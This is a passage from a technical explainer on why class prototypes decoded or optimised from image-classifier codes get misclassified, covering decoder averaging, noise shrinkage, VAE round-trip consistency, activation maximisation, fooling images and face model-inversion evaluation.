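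|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 19 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 98% | 20 |
| **1** | 0 | 17 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 95% | 20 |
| **2** | 0 | 0 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 11 | 0 | 88% | 19 |
| **3** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 0 | 90% | 19 |
| **4** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 14 | 91% | 13 |
| **5** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 13 | 0 | 87% | 18 |
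| **6** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 16 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 94% | 20 |
| **7** | 0 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 24% | 19 |
| **8** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 99% | 20 |
| **9** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 9 | 90% | 12 |

The artificial codes succeed 112 times out of 200, or 56%, and the real codes 180 times, or 90%.

The classifier labels 65 of the 200 decoded images as an 8, although only 20 of the codes were meant to produce an 8. Most of the extra 8s come from the codes for 2, 3 and 5. The decoder handles real codes for those digits well, so the artificial codes are probably the problem. They may lie too close to the average of all codes. Decoding that average would test this. If the result is also an 8, moving the artificial codes farther from the average should help.

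*Data Safety* (2026) found a similar pattern in synthetic pictures of animals and vehicles. In one of its two datasets, classifiers often mistook frogs, cats and deer for birds but made fewer errors on trucks and ships. The pattern was weaker in the other dataset, so the method of producing the images evidently affected its strength.

The classifier confuses similar classes. It often labels images decoded from codes for 4 as 9, and vice versa. The control is also poor for these two digits, so changing the artificial codes will not fully solve the problem. The decoder probably blurs the gap at the top of the 4, which distinguishes it from a 9.

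The classifier's errors on original, undecoded images are also worth checking. *Relative Classification Accuracy* (2026), a study of generated K-pop faces, examines these errors first. If the classifier already confuses two singers in real photographs, that confusion, rather than a fault in the generator, may explain why it assigns a generated face to the wrong singer.

An image assigned to the wrong class can still be close to the intended one. In *General and Efficient Steering of Diffusion Models* (2026), a diffusion model generated pictures of the kuvasz, a large white dog. A separate classifier labelled 30.5% of them kuvasz, 20.7% malamute, 10.9% Great Pyrenees and 9.0% Eskimo dog. Kuvasz was among its top five classes for 74.2% of the images, so most had the right general appearance. If images decoded from all 20 codes for 4 were confidently classified as 9, and those for 9 as 4, that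 would suggest a simpler mistake, such as two files listing the classes in different orders.

**Confidence is low.** The classifier assigns the images for 7 to seven different digits, with a median top probability of only 24%. Real 7s decode well, so the problem is probably in the artificial codes for that class. They might, for example, fall between the clusters for barred and unbarred 7s. If confidence were low in every row but normal in the control, the first thing to check would be the scale of the artificial codes. If it were also low in the control, the cause would more likely be the image format or a blurry decoder.

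A small difference should be checked with more data before anyone tries to explain it. The codes for 6 failed four times and the real 6s never did, but with 20 codes in each group, a gap at least that large in either direction would arise by chance about one time in ten.

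## Why a plausible code can still decode to the wrong class

When a classifier assigns the image decoded from a well-chosen code to the wrong class, the problem is in the decoder or in how the classifier responds to decoded images. Several mechanisms can cause this error, and each has effects that researchers can test for.

### The average of a class can fall outside the class

A decoder trained on squared pixel error returns one image per code. Training compares that image with every training image that produced the code, and the image with the smallest total error is their average:

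g(z) = E[x | f(x) = z]

The right-hand side is the average of all images x that the classifier f maps to the code z. The classifier may map this average image to a different code.

Suppose a classifier assigns a two-pixel image to class A if either pixel is brighter than 0.7, and to class B otherwise. The code records only the class, and class A consists of equal numbers of the images (1, 0) and (0, 1). The decoder's best output for class A is then their average, (0.5, 0.5), which the classifier assigns to class B.

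The squared error of this grey image is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 for either original. A decoder that always drew (1, 0) would have an error of 0 for half the images and 2 for the other half, or 1 on average. Training therefore leads the decoder to draw the grey image, even though it is in the wrong class. Choosing a better code can't help, because every image in class A produces the same code. Neither can more training, because the decoder already has the lowest error possible for a single output.

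Something similar can happen with handwriting. Some people's 1s lean left and others' lean right. The average of these 1s is wide at the top and bottom and narrow in the middle, so it looks more like an 8 than any of the originals does.

The less information a code contains, the more images the decoder has to average. A full set of logits still contains hints about slant and position that a class label lacks. Truncating the training codes to one entry, as Yang and colleagues did for their 530 faces, prepares the decoder for one-hot codes but also makes it average more images for each code.

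To test for averaging, a researcher can take the 50 or so real images whose codes lie closest to the artificial code, average them pixel by pixel and classify the result. If the classifier assigns the individual images to the intended class but their average to the same wrong class as the decoded prototype, averaging is enough to explain the failure. If it assigns the average to the intended class, averaging is probably not the cause.

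A decoder can avoid this problem by producing one of the possible images rather than their average, as the adversarial and diffusion decoders described earlier do. In the two-pixel example, such a decoder would pick (1, 0) or (0, 1) at random, and the classifier would assign either one to class A. Its average squared error would be 1, twice that of the grey image, so comparing decoders by pixel error would favor the wrong one.

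### Why a linear encoder does not have this problem

A linear encoder multiplies the image by a matrix, f(x) = Ax. The code of an average of images is then the average of their codes, so the mean of many images with code z also has code z.

The best linear decoder has the same property. Subtract the average image from every image, so that the mean is zero, and let Σ be the covariance matrix of the pixels. The linear decoder with the smallest squared error is

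g(z) = ΣAᵀ(AΣAᵀ)⁻¹ z

where Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns swapped. Encoding the decoded image gives

f(g(z)) = AΣAᵀ(AΣAᵀ)⁻¹ z = z

because the matrix AΣAᵀ and its inverse cancel. The inverse exists as long as no entry of the code is a fixed combination of the others.

For example, let the code be the sum of two uncorrelated pixels with variances of 3 and 1. The decoder then multiplies the code by (0.75, 0.25), so a code of 4 decodes to (3, 1), whose sum is 4. The original image might have been a different one with the same code, such as (2, 2) or (5, −1).

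Libman, Ehrlich and colleagues (2026) note in *Déjà-VAE* that a matrix which reduces the number of dimensions can have many right inverses, meaning decoders whose output always encodes back to the exact code they were given. For instance, another decoder could split the code equally between the two pixels, turning 4 into (2, 2).

The result holds for every code, even a one-hot code that no real image has produced. So a round trip can return the wrong class only if the encoder is nonlinear, the codes contain noise, or the decoder fits poorly. The two-pixel classifier was nonlinear because it compared the brighter pixel with a threshold.

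A poor fit is the easiest of these to check. If longer training or a larger decoder raises the agreement on real codes, the original decoder had not learned enough. If neither helps, the cause is more likely noise or nonlinearity.

### Noise pulls codes towards the common classes

A VAE's decoder trains on codes with random noise added. Let C = AΣAᵀ be the covariance of the codes before the noise, and let s be the variance of the noise in each entry. The best linear decoder becomes ΣAᵀ(C + sI)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix. The round trip now multiplies each code's deviation from the mean code by

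C(C + sI)⁻¹

For a code with one entry, this is C / (C + s). If the codes and the noise both have a variance of 1, the round trip halves the distance to the mean.

*The Autoencoding Variational Autoencoder* (Cemgil, Ghaisas and colleagues, 2020) derives a factor of the same form for probabilistic principal component analysis, a linear version of the VAE. There the noise is in the pixels, and the factor approaches 1 as the noise disappears.

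Penalising large decoder weights, a common way to prevent overfitting, affects a linear decoder in the same way as noise, so even a decoder for noise-free logits can shrink codes. In the example with the sum of two pixels, where the codes have a variance of 4, a penalty equivalent to s = 1 changes the decoder's weights from (0.75, 0.25) to (0.6, 0.2). A code of 4 then decodes to an image whose pixels sum to 3.2.

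#### An example with two classes

Shrinking a code towards the mean changes its class when the mean lies on the other side of the boundary. Suppose that 30% of the training images belong to a minority class with the code (1, 0), and 70% to a majority class with the code (0, 1). The mean code is (0.3, 0.7), and the variance along the line between the two codes is 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. With a noise variance of 1.68, the factor is

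0.42 / (0.42 + 1.68) = 0.2

The code (1, 0) deviates from the mean by (0.7, −0.7). The round trip shrinks this deviation to (0.14, −0.14), so the code returns as (0.44, 0.56) and the larger entry now belongs to the majority class. The majority class's code returns as (0.24, 0.76) and keeps its class.

This can happen with nonlinear decoders too. With so much noise, an input of exactly (1, 0) may well have started as the majority code (0, 1). Bayes' rule gives a 44% probability that it came from the minority class and a 56% probability that it came from the majority. A decoder of any form that minimises squared error would mix the two classes in those proportions.

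The failure needs both noise and unequal classes. With two equally common classes, the mean is exactly halfway between the codes, so shrinking never carries a code across the boundary. If the minority's share is p, its code keeps its class as long as the noise variance is below

p(1 − p) / (0.5 − p)

The limit is 1.05 for a share of 30%, so the example uses a lot of noise. For a share of 5%, the limit is only 0.11, and a standard deviation of a third of a unit would exceed it.

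MNIST has roughly equal numbers of each digit, but shrinkage can still swap similar digits because the shrinkage factor depends on direction. It is smallest in directions where real codes hardly vary. Suppose that the logits for 3 and 8 usually rise and fall together, so their difference varies little, and that the average image scores one point higher for 8 than for 3. A particular 3 has a logit of 5 for 3 and 4 for 8, a difference of +1, which is two points above the average difference of −1. If the round trip multiplies those two points by 0.2, the new difference is −1 + 0.2 × 2 = −0.6, and the classifier labels the image an 8.

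The test for shrinkage is to send real codes through the round trip and plot the returned values against the originals, both measured along the line between two class means. A slope of 1 means there is no shrinkage. A slope well below 1, with the values drawn towards the overall mean, matches the examples above.

The most direct fix is to train the decoder with less noise. Balancing the classes also helps. In the two-class example, if the classes were equal in size and the noise stayed the same, (1, 0) would come back as about (0.61, 0.39), which is blurred but correct. Another option is to exaggerate the code before decoding it. A linear decoder would turn (3.8, −2.8) into an image that returns exactly (1, 0), but that code lies far from both classes, and a deep decoder may produce nonsense there.

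#### Generators that return the majority

A large generator can favour common attributes even without an encoder or noisy codes. Wen, Benitez-Quiroz and colleagues (2021) studied this in *Diamond in the rough*, using PGAN, a generative adversarial network trained on CelebA. They started from a random code, searched for a second code that produced nearly the same face, and kept moving in the direction from the first to the second. The faces became more realistic up to what the researchers call a protoimage, which resembles the average of part of the training set. The next step produced a different person, and image quality then declined.

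The protoimages looked alike even though their codes were far apart, and they had the majority's attributes. On CelebA, all were women, although the dataset also contains many men. On a dataset of churches, all were white churches. The shrinkage formula doesn't apply to this generator, so the result is only analogous to the two-class example. But it shows that a realistic, typical-looking image can belong to the majority class regardless of where the search began.

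Holding the class fixed may prevent this. Wen and colleagues repeated the walk with BigGAN, which takes the class as a separate input, and left that input unchanged. The images came to resemble the chosen class more closely, but attributes within the class, such as the colour of a church, could still follow the majority.

### Encoders train on real images only

A linear encoder applies the same formula to every image, but a deep network learns its responses from real images. Ordinary training doesn't control how the network encodes a decoder's output.

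Cemgil and colleagues found that a VAE does not necessarily encode typical images from its own decoder consistently. Training makes the encoder and decoder agree only on the training images. The decoder can also produce images between those examples, and training does not constrain how the encoder maps them. This would be true even if training reached the best possible value of its objective.

They illustrated the problem with a small model in which images and codes take only a limited set of values, so the encoder and decoder are tables of probabilities. The two tables matched closely for values in the dataset. Outside the dataset, neighbouring inputs had very different codes, and the encoder mapped inputs that the decoder often produced to unrelated codes.

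The mismatch also appeared on ColorMNIST, a version of MNIST with coloured digits. When Cemgil and colleagues repeatedly encoded and decoded an image with an ordinary VAE, the results drifted from the original. Much larger models drift too. Libman and colleagues passed each of 179 images through the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion 1.5 25 times without editing them. Between the fifth and the 25th round, the images lost 12.5 decibels of quality, equivalent to an 18-fold rise in squared pixel error.

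#### Where repeated round trips lead

Repeating the round trip in the two-class example takes (1, 0) to (0.44, 0.56), then to (0.33, 0.67), and eventually to the mean code of (0.3, 0.7). A point that nearby codes move toward in this way is called an attractor. A linear autoencoder of this kind has one attractor, but a deep autoencoder can have many.

Fumero, Moschella and colleagues (2025) argue in *Navigating the Latent Space Dynamics of Neural Models* that most autoencoders behave this way near their training data. Small codes, weight penalties, the VAE's penalty on its codes and training on altered images all push the network to map nearby codes closer together. They prove that, under idealised conditions, each round trip moves a code in the direction in which the density of real codes rises fastest.

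This may explain why a code near the edge of its class can change class, since the nearest dense region may belong to a different digit. In an MNIST autoencoder whose codes had 128 numbers, Fumero and colleagues found that all codes led to a single attractor at the start of training, and that the number of attractors grew as training continued. So if nearly every artificial code ends up in the same class after a few round trips, the network may not have trained for long enough. They did not record which digit each attractor represented, so the link to class errors is a conjecture.

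#### Training the encoder on decoded images

Cemgil and colleagues' remedy, the autoencoding VAE or AVAE, adds decoded images to the encoder's training:

1. Encode a real image x and draw a code z from the resulting distribution.
2. Decode z into a new image.
3. Encode the new image to get a second code, z′.
4. Add a reward for z′ being close to z, and use it to correct the encoder but not the decoder.

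The reward is the log probability of z′ under a normal distribution with mean ρz and variance 1 − ρ² in each coordinate. ρ controls how closely the codes must match, from no connection between z′ and z at ρ = 0 to identical codes at ρ = 1. The main comparison used ρ = 0.975, which allows a standard deviation of about 0.22. Another term stops the encoder from reducing the spread of z′ to zero.

To measure the effect, they froze each encoder, trained a simple linear classifier on its codes and attacked the images. The attack searches for a change to the pixels that makes the classifier give a different answer, with a limit on how far any pixel may move on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows digit accuracy on ColorMNIST, including results for the smooth encoder, an earlier method that uses such attacks during training.

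| Training | No attack | Changes up to 0.1 | Changes up to 0.2 | Relative time | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary VAE | 93.8% | 5.8% | 0.0% | 1 | 12.44 |
| Smooth encoder, attacks up to 0.1 | 94.3% | 89.6% | 1.8% | 4 | 13.01 |
| Smooth encoder, attacks up to 0.2 | 95.7% | 92.6% | 87.3% | 4 | 11.72 |
| AVAE | 97.3% | 88.1% | 54.8% | 1.5 | 15.46 |
| AVAE training added afterwards | 94.1% | 72.8% | 20.8% | 1.5 | 12.44 |

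The consistency term made the encoder far less sensitive to small changes, although AVAE training never included an attack. It also slightly reduced image quality, raising FID from 12.44 to 15.46 (lower is better). Cemgil and colleagues suggest that the extra constraint on the encoder may be responsible.

The benefit varied more on CelebA. Under attacks of up to 0.1, accuracy was 91.5% for moustaches and 68.9% for glasses, but 3.6% for smiling and 7.3% for lipstick. Some of the apparent robustness may come from class imbalance. Few of the celebrities have a moustache, so a classifier that nearly always predicts "no moustache" would score well, and an attack would rarely change its prediction.

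The method in the last row of the ColorMNIST table is the most useful one for someone who already has a trained VAE with class coordinates. It corrects the encoder using only images that the decoder generates, so it needs no training data. The decoder stays fixed, so the FID doesn't change.

None of these results measures round-trip agreement for hand-written class codes. AVAE training also changes the encoder, so if the encoder is the target classifier, training turns it into a different classifier. Wu and colleagues' training on decoded images, described earlier, has the same limitation.

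A researcher can still use a copy of the classifier for diagnosis by training it on decoded images, labelled with the class of their codes, and testing it on other decoded images. If the copy identifies the intended class but the original doesn't, the images contain the class information in a form that the original doesn't respond to. If the copy also fails, the information is probably missing, and the decoder needs attention.

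### Small artefacts and blur

A decoded image can be close to a real one at every pixel and still get a different label. Suppose the difference between the scores for 4 and 9 is a weighted sum of the 784 pixels, and each weight is +0.1 or −0.1. The decoder is off by 0.05 at every pixel. If the signs of these errors are random, they largely cancel, and the difference typically changes by

0.05 × 0.1 × √784 = 0.14

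If every error has the sign that favours the 9, they add up instead:

0.05 × 0.1 × 784 = 3.9

That is enough to reverse odds of almost 50 to 1. The total pixel error is the same in both cases, so it can't distinguish them.

In the worst case, accuracy for the ordinary VAE in the table above fell from 93.8% to 5.8%, even though no pixel changed by more than 0.1. A decoder's errors usually do less harm, because nobody has chosen them to fool the classifier. But a decoder tends to repeat the same faults in every image, such as softened edges or a faint grid, and a repeated fault can consistently favour one class.

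Adversarial training reduces this sensitivity, but it mainly protects against changes of the size used in training. The smooth encoder trained on attacks of up to 0.1 still had 89.6% accuracy at that limit, but only 1.8% at twice the limit. Blur changes some pixels much more, by about 0.5 when it turns a white pixel at the edge of a stroke grey. A classifier that is robust to small attacks may therefore still misclassify a blurred digit. This may be one reason the robust classifier in Teterwak and colleagues' round-trip test did only slightly better than the standard one.

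Two tests can separate blur from finer artefacts. The first is to blur real images until they are about as soft as the decoded ones, then classify them. If real 4s become 9s, blur alone explains the error. The second starts with a real image x whose decoded copy g(f(x)) returns the wrong class, and mixes the two:

(1 − a) x + a g(f(x))

The researcher raises a from 0 to 1 and notes where the label changes. If it changes at a = 0.1, when the mixture still looks almost identical to the original, the classifier is probably responding to a subtle pattern. If it changes only near a = 1, the loss of visible detail is the more likely cause.

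A decoder that makes sharper images addresses blur, while the feature loss described earlier, computed with the target classifier, addresses subtle patterns. Adversarial training of the classifier is useful only as a comparison, because it changes the classifier.

### Consistency losses for a fixed classifier

If the classifier has to stay as it is, the decoder can learn to produce images that return their codes. The usual way is to add a consistency loss to the reconstruction error:

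L = ||g(f(x)) − x||² + λ ||f(g(z)) − z||²

The second term penalises any difference between a code z and the code the classifier returns for the image decoded from z. The gradient passes back through the classifier to the decoder, but the classifier's weights don't change. λ sets the weight of this term. The term needs no original image, so it can include artificial codes as well as real ones.

*REED-VAE* applies a related idea to the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion. Almog, Shamir and Fried (2025) freeze the encoder and train the decoder. They repeatedly encode and decode each training image, then penalise the difference between the last image and the first reconstruction. Training on more than six rounds from the start failed to converge, so they began with four, added one whenever progress stalled and stopped after 20.

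| Squared pixel error after | 5 rounds | 15 rounds | 25 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original decoder | 0.0031 | 0.0126 | 0.034 |
| Trained on 2 rounds | 0.0024 | 0.0069 | 0.014 |
| Full method | 0.0019 | 0.0055 | 0.010 |

Even two rounds of training cut the error after 25 round trips by more than half, so a decoder can learn to suit a fixed encoder. A class prototype is an easier task because it needs only one round trip. However, Almog and colleagues measured how well the images survived, not whether they kept their class. Their decoder also starts to deteriorate after 30 or more round trips.

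*Sphere Encoder 2* (2026) compares codes instead of images. It trains a decoder for a frozen general-purpose image encoder, DINOv3, and one term in its objective penalises the angle between the code of the generated image and the code of the original. Removing the loss terms one at a time showed that each improved the generated images. This suggests that consistency need not reduce image quality as it did in AVAE, though image quality is a different measure from round-trip agreement.

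#### What a consistency loss cannot guarantee

With a VAE encoder, the loss can't reach zero even when the round trip is right on average. *What Makes a Latent Space Shared?* (2026), a paper on models of human motion, splits the expected squared error into the squared distance between the original code and the mean of the returned code, plus the total variance that the encoder adds. With ten coordinates and a variance of 0.05 in each, an error of 0.5 would remain even if the mean returned code matched the original. The encoder's mean is therefore better for testing the agreement.

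The same paper points out that a consistent round trip does not show that a coordinate has its intended meaning. Suppose a jointly trained encoder and decoder both use the entry for 4 to represent 9s. The code for 4 decodes to a 9, and the encoder maps that picture back to the code for 4, so the round trip succeeds even though the picture shows the wrong digit. A person or a separate classifier with its own fixed labels would catch this error.

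Libman and colleagues' *Déjà-VAE* shows how little an image has to change for the code to return exactly. They build the exact round trip of Ehrlich and colleagues into both halves of an existing autoencoder, without training it. Their method reserves a few directions in the image along which real images hardly vary. The modified decoder works as follows:

1. Decode z with the original decoder and clear the reserved directions.
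2. Encode the cleared image with the original encoder to get a code t.
3. Write (z − t) / c into the reserved directions, where c is a fixed number.

The modified encoder multiplies the reserved part by c and adds the result to the code of the cleared image. If z is 5, t is 4.2 and c is 2, the decoder stores 0.4, and the encoder recovers 2 × 0.4 + 4.2 = 5.

The method corrects any mistake in the code apart from rounding errors. Between the fifth and the 25th round, the images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 lost 0.57 decibels, compared with 12.5 for the original autoencoder. On version 2.1, the method kept images closer to the originals than the *REED-VAE* decoder did after 25 rounds.

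The correction is almost invisible, typically changing the decoder's images by less than 1% of the brightness range. If the original decoder produced an unreadable 5, the modified one would produce practically the same image, but the round trip would now succeed. As before, the guarantee doesn't cover an unaltered target classifier.

### Adding the classifier's loss to the decoder's

A developer who cares only about the class can replace the code-matching term with the classifier's ordinary training loss. When the decoder draws an image for the class "5", the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the target classifier gives to 5. This directly rewards round-trip agreement, so agreement will usually rise. The picture may look the same, because the decoder can often raise that probability without redrawing the digit.

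In the two-pixel example, the grey image (0.5, 0.5) has an average squared error of 0.5 and belongs to class B. Brightening one pixel slightly, to (0.71, 0.5), moves the image into class A with the smallest increase in error, to 0.54. The classifier now assigns the image to class A, but it is hardly closer to (1, 0) than the grey image was. Drawing (1, 0) would raise the error to 1, so a decoder that also minimises pixel error is unlikely to do so.

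The same trade-off exists in a full-sized image. The weighted sum that separated 4 from 9 has weights of +0.1 or −0.1 on 784 pixels. If the decoder shifts every pixel by 0.02 in the direction that favours the 4, the score difference rises by 1.6 and the total squared error rises by 784 × 0.02² = 0.31. A decoder with a mean squared error of 0.01 per pixel already has a total of 7.8, so the shift adds about 4%. To fix the image properly, the decoder would have to open the gap at the top of the 4. If the code doesn't record where the gap belongs, drawing it in the wrong place could add far more to the squared error.

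The gradient-guided faces in Ehrlich and colleagues' comparison, described earlier, are evidence of this effect. That method doesn't train a decoder, but it uses the same kind of signal. The table shows the share of attributes matched at increasing guidance strengths, as measured by the guiding classifier and by an independent one.

| Strength of the push | Guiding classifier | Independent classifier | FID |
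|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90.4% | 83.7% | 120.0 |
| 0.5 | 91.7% | 80.0% | 101.4 |
| 1.0 | 92.2% | 73.0% | 185.4 |

Between the weakest and the strongest setting, agreement with the guiding classifier rose by almost two points, while agreement with the independent classifier fell by more than ten. The images were most realistic, as measured by FID, at the middle setting and much less realistic at the strongest.

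With this loss, the target classifier's agreement is therefore no longer a good test of the decoder. An evaluation classifier not used in the training is a better test, if it labels real images well. If agreement with the target rises from 60% to 95% and agreement with the evaluation classifier stays at 60%, the decoder has probably learned patterns that work only on the target. If both rise, the images may have improved, but two classifiers trained on the same data can respond to the same patterns, so it is useful to check whether people who don't know the intended class can name the digits.

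## Optimising an image until the classifier agrees

Training a decoder on the classifier's own loss changes every image the decoder makes. A researcher who needs only one prototype can leave the networks unchanged and adjust the image itself to raise the target classifier's score for the intended class. This method is called activation maximisation, and its result is an optimised prototype. The search can continue until the classifier assigns the image to the intended class, which avoids the misclassification that affects decoded prototypes, but the image may not look like a member of that class.

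### Searching over pixels

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, searched for images of ImageNet classes by maximising

S_c(x) − λ||x||²

Here S_c(x) is the logit of class c for the image x, ||x||² is the sum of the squared pixel values, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A pixel value of zero represents the average over the training images, so the penalty keeps the result close to that average. The search has five steps.

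1. Start from an image of zeros.
2. Run the classifier and read off the logit of class c.
3. Compute the gradient, which shows how a small change in each pixel would affect the objective. This takes the same backward pass as training a network, but the weights stay fixed.
4. Move every pixel a small distance in the direction that raises the objective.
5. Repeat until the objective stops rising, then add the average image back.

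Other researchers had already used this kind of search on networks trained without labels. Simonyan and colleagues point out that nobody knows in advance which unit in those networks responds to which class, whereas a classifier has one output for each class.

They maximised the logit because a class's probability can rise without any new evidence for the class. Suppose all ten logits of a digit classifier start at 0 and the search lowers nine of them to −10. The probability of the tenth class rises from 10% to 99.96%, although its logit hasn't changed. When they tried maximising the probability, the class was less visible in the images.

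Maximising the logit has a drawback too, because it doesn't guarantee that the classifier will return the intended class. A search that raises the logit for 3 from 0 to 9 may also raise the logit for the similar digit 8 to 10, and the classifier then returns an 8. The researcher therefore has to check which class the classifier returns, and continue or restart the search if it is the wrong one.

The penalty does little to make the image natural. In the version of Bayes' rule given in the first section, −λ||x||² takes the place of log p(x), the plausibility of the image. It would be the right formula if every pixel varied independently around its average, as in television static. A linear classifier with the score w·x shows the effect. Its optimised image is

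x = w / (2λ)

which is a picture of the classifier's weights. Take the weighted sum from the previous section that separates 4 from 9, with a weight of +0.1 or −0.1 on each of 784 pixels. If λ is 0.1, every pixel moves 0.5 above or below its average, and the score difference rises by 784 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 39.2. The classifier is then practically certain that the image is a 4. If the positive and negative weights are scattered at random, the image is static.

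### High confidence in unrecognisable images

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) showed in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* that deep classifiers have the same weakness. They mainly used an evolutionary algorithm, which needs no gradients. The algorithm stores the highest-scoring image so far for each class, picks one of these images, alters it at random and classifies the result. The new image replaces the stored one for any class in which it scores higher.

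They used two kinds of image. In the first, each pixel could change independently. In the second, a small network computed each pixel's colour from its position, which tends to produce symmetrical or repeating patterns. The table shows the median confidence in the intended class.

| Classifier | Kind of image | Generations | Median confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Independent pixels | 200 | 99.99% |
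| MNIST | Patterns | 200 | 99.99% |
| ImageNet | Independent pixels | 20,000 | 21.59% |
| ImageNet | Patterns | 5,000 | 88.11% |

The images for the digit classifier looked nothing like handwritten digits. Varying each pixel independently worked less well on ImageNet, but for 45 of the 1,000 classes the algorithm still found images that the classifier labelled with at least 99% confidence. Nguyen and colleagues also repeated the gradient search of Simonyan and colleagues and again reached 99.99% confidence with mostly unrecognisable images. Adding a penalty made the images easier to recognise but slightly lowered the confidence.

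The patterns were still related to their classes. Images for the digit 1 tended to contain vertical bars, and those for 2 a horizontal bar in the lower half. An image for "starfish" had the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, and one for "baseball" had red stitching on white. An image can get a high score with only the features that separate its class from the others, even if they don't form an object. Many of the images repeated one feature over and over, and removing some of the copies often lowered the classifier's confidence slightly.

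Nguyen and colleagues' main explanation is that a classifier divides the space of all possible images among its classes, while real images occupy only a small part of each class's region. An image can lie in the region for 5, far from every boundary, and still be far from any real 5. The classifier's confidence depends on the boundaries, so it doesn't measure how close the image is to real 5s.

They also tried teaching the classifier to reject such images by adding an extra class for them and retraining it. For the digit classifier, 15 rounds of retraining made no difference. For the ImageNet classifier, one round cut the median confidence of newly evolved patterns from 88.1% to 11.7%, but the retrained classifier also put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures into the extra class. People had made these pictures with the same kind of pattern-drawing network, so the classifier had apparently learned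 to detect that style of drawing. A search over another kind of image might still have fooled it.

### Searching a generator's codes

The next change was to search over codes instead of pixels. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, maximised

S_c(G(z)) − λ||z||

where G is a generator that turns the code z into an image. For G they used Dosovitskiy and Brox's three-loss decoder for FC6, a layer of CaffeNet, which is a close relative of AlexNet. The method therefore uses an ordinary decoder but finds the code by searching instead of writing it by hand.

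1. Encode real images and record the usual range of each entry in their codes.
2. Choose a starting code and decode it.
3. Classify the image and pass the gradient back through the classifier and then through the generator to the code.
4. Change the code slightly to raise the objective. If an entry leaves its usual range, set it to the nearest limit.
5. Repeat, keeping both networks fixed.

The fourth step kept values between zero and three standard deviations, and Nguyen and colleagues found that these limits improved the images substantially. This fits the earlier finding that a decoder works best on codes like those it was trained on. The limits apply to each entry separately, so the search can still produce combinations of values that no real image has.

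The choice of layer also mattered. Codes from FC6 gave the best images, while codes from earlier convolutional layers gave images that repeated the same fragment many times. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that this happens because the earlier layers have many more entries and each entry affects only a small patch, so the search has to adjust patches all over the image without any information about the whole.

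The best images look almost real. An image for "lawn mower" includes grass, which suggests that the classifier uses grass as evidence for a lawn mower. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the classifier's last layer retains much of an object's overall structure. The fooling images of 2014 had suggested instead that networks mostly learn small and medium-sized features.

Both studies used close relatives of AlexNet, and they differed most in which images the search could reach. Some of the structure may come from the generator, although the 2016 paper argues that it doesn't. Dosovitskiy and Brox's decoders produced somewhat realistic images even from random codes.

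Nguyen and colleagues also found no correlation between how strongly a unit responded to an image and how recognisable the image was, so the strength of the response can't be used to pick the clearest prototype. They chose the search settings by image quality instead, so the published examples show the method at its best.

Image quality was highest when the target was CaffeNet itself and lower for the deeper GoogLeNet and ResNet. The cause might be the difference in architecture, or the gradient might weaken as it passes through more layers. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) addresses deeper networks by constraining the strengths of an image's spatial frequencies during the search.

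### Faces that only the classifiers recognise

In a face-recognition classifier, each class is one person, so a good prototype is a portrait of that person. Model inversion is the attempt to recover such information about the training data from the trained model. *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation* (Ho, Koh and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2015 paper by Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart among the early work showing that models can leak facial information. Model inversion sets a stricter standard for the image, which has to resemble a particular person as well as score highly for the class.

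Yang and colleagues' decoder for 530 faces is one approach to this problem. Most recent methods search a generator's codes, as in the previous subsection, but maximise the log of the class probability instead of the logit.

Researchers usually measure success with an evaluation classifier, a second network trained on the same private photographs to tell the same people apart. A reconstruction counts as a success if this classifier assigns it to the target person. Researchers have reported success rates above 90% for several recent methods.

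To test the measure itself, Ho and colleagues first identified reconstructions that didn't show the target person. They defined these as images that an ideal judge would reject. In place of that judge they used Gemini 2.0, a general-purpose model that takes images and text. They gave it each reconstruction with four real photographs of the person and asked whether they showed the same individual.

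Ho and colleagues then counted how often an evaluation classifier still assigned the rejected images to the target person. For comparison, they used the same number of photographs of strangers, each paired with a randomly chosen person from the dataset.

| Dataset | Target classifier | Evaluation classifier | Rejected reconstructions accepted | Strangers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceScrub | ResNet18 | InceptionV3 | 89.04% | 0.94% |
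| FaceScrub | ResNet18 | MaxViT | 73.95% | 0.22% |
| CelebA | VGG16 | FaceNet112 | 97.55% | 0.00% |

The evaluation classifiers therefore accepted most of the images they should have rejected, but they hardly ever matched a stranger's face to the chosen person.

Ho and colleagues conclude that many of these reconstructions contain the kind of adversarial patterns described earlier. The comparison with strangers doesn't fully establish this. FaceScrub has 530 people, so a classifier guessing at random would match a stranger to the chosen person 0.19% of the time, which makes rates near zero unsurprising. But the reconstructions came from a search that raised the target classifier's score for one person.

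A closer comparison would use photographs of strangers whom the target classifier mistakes for that person. If the evaluation classifier often made the same mistakes, some accepted reconstructions might resemble the person only partly, such as in the hairline. In either case, acceptance by the evaluation classifier is poor evidence that an image shows the right person.

#### Why errors transfer between classifiers

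Two classifiers trained on the same images for the same task tend to learn similar ways of telling the classes apart. A pattern that exploits one can therefore work on the other, even if the ways they learned are only roughly similar.

Take the linear classifier for 4 and 9 again, with the static image that raised its score by 39.2. Suppose that a second classifier also has weights of +0.1 or −0.1, and that their signs agree with the first classifier's on 60% of the pixels. The agreeing pixels raise its score and the others lower it, for a net change of

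784 × 0.5 × 0.1 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 7.84

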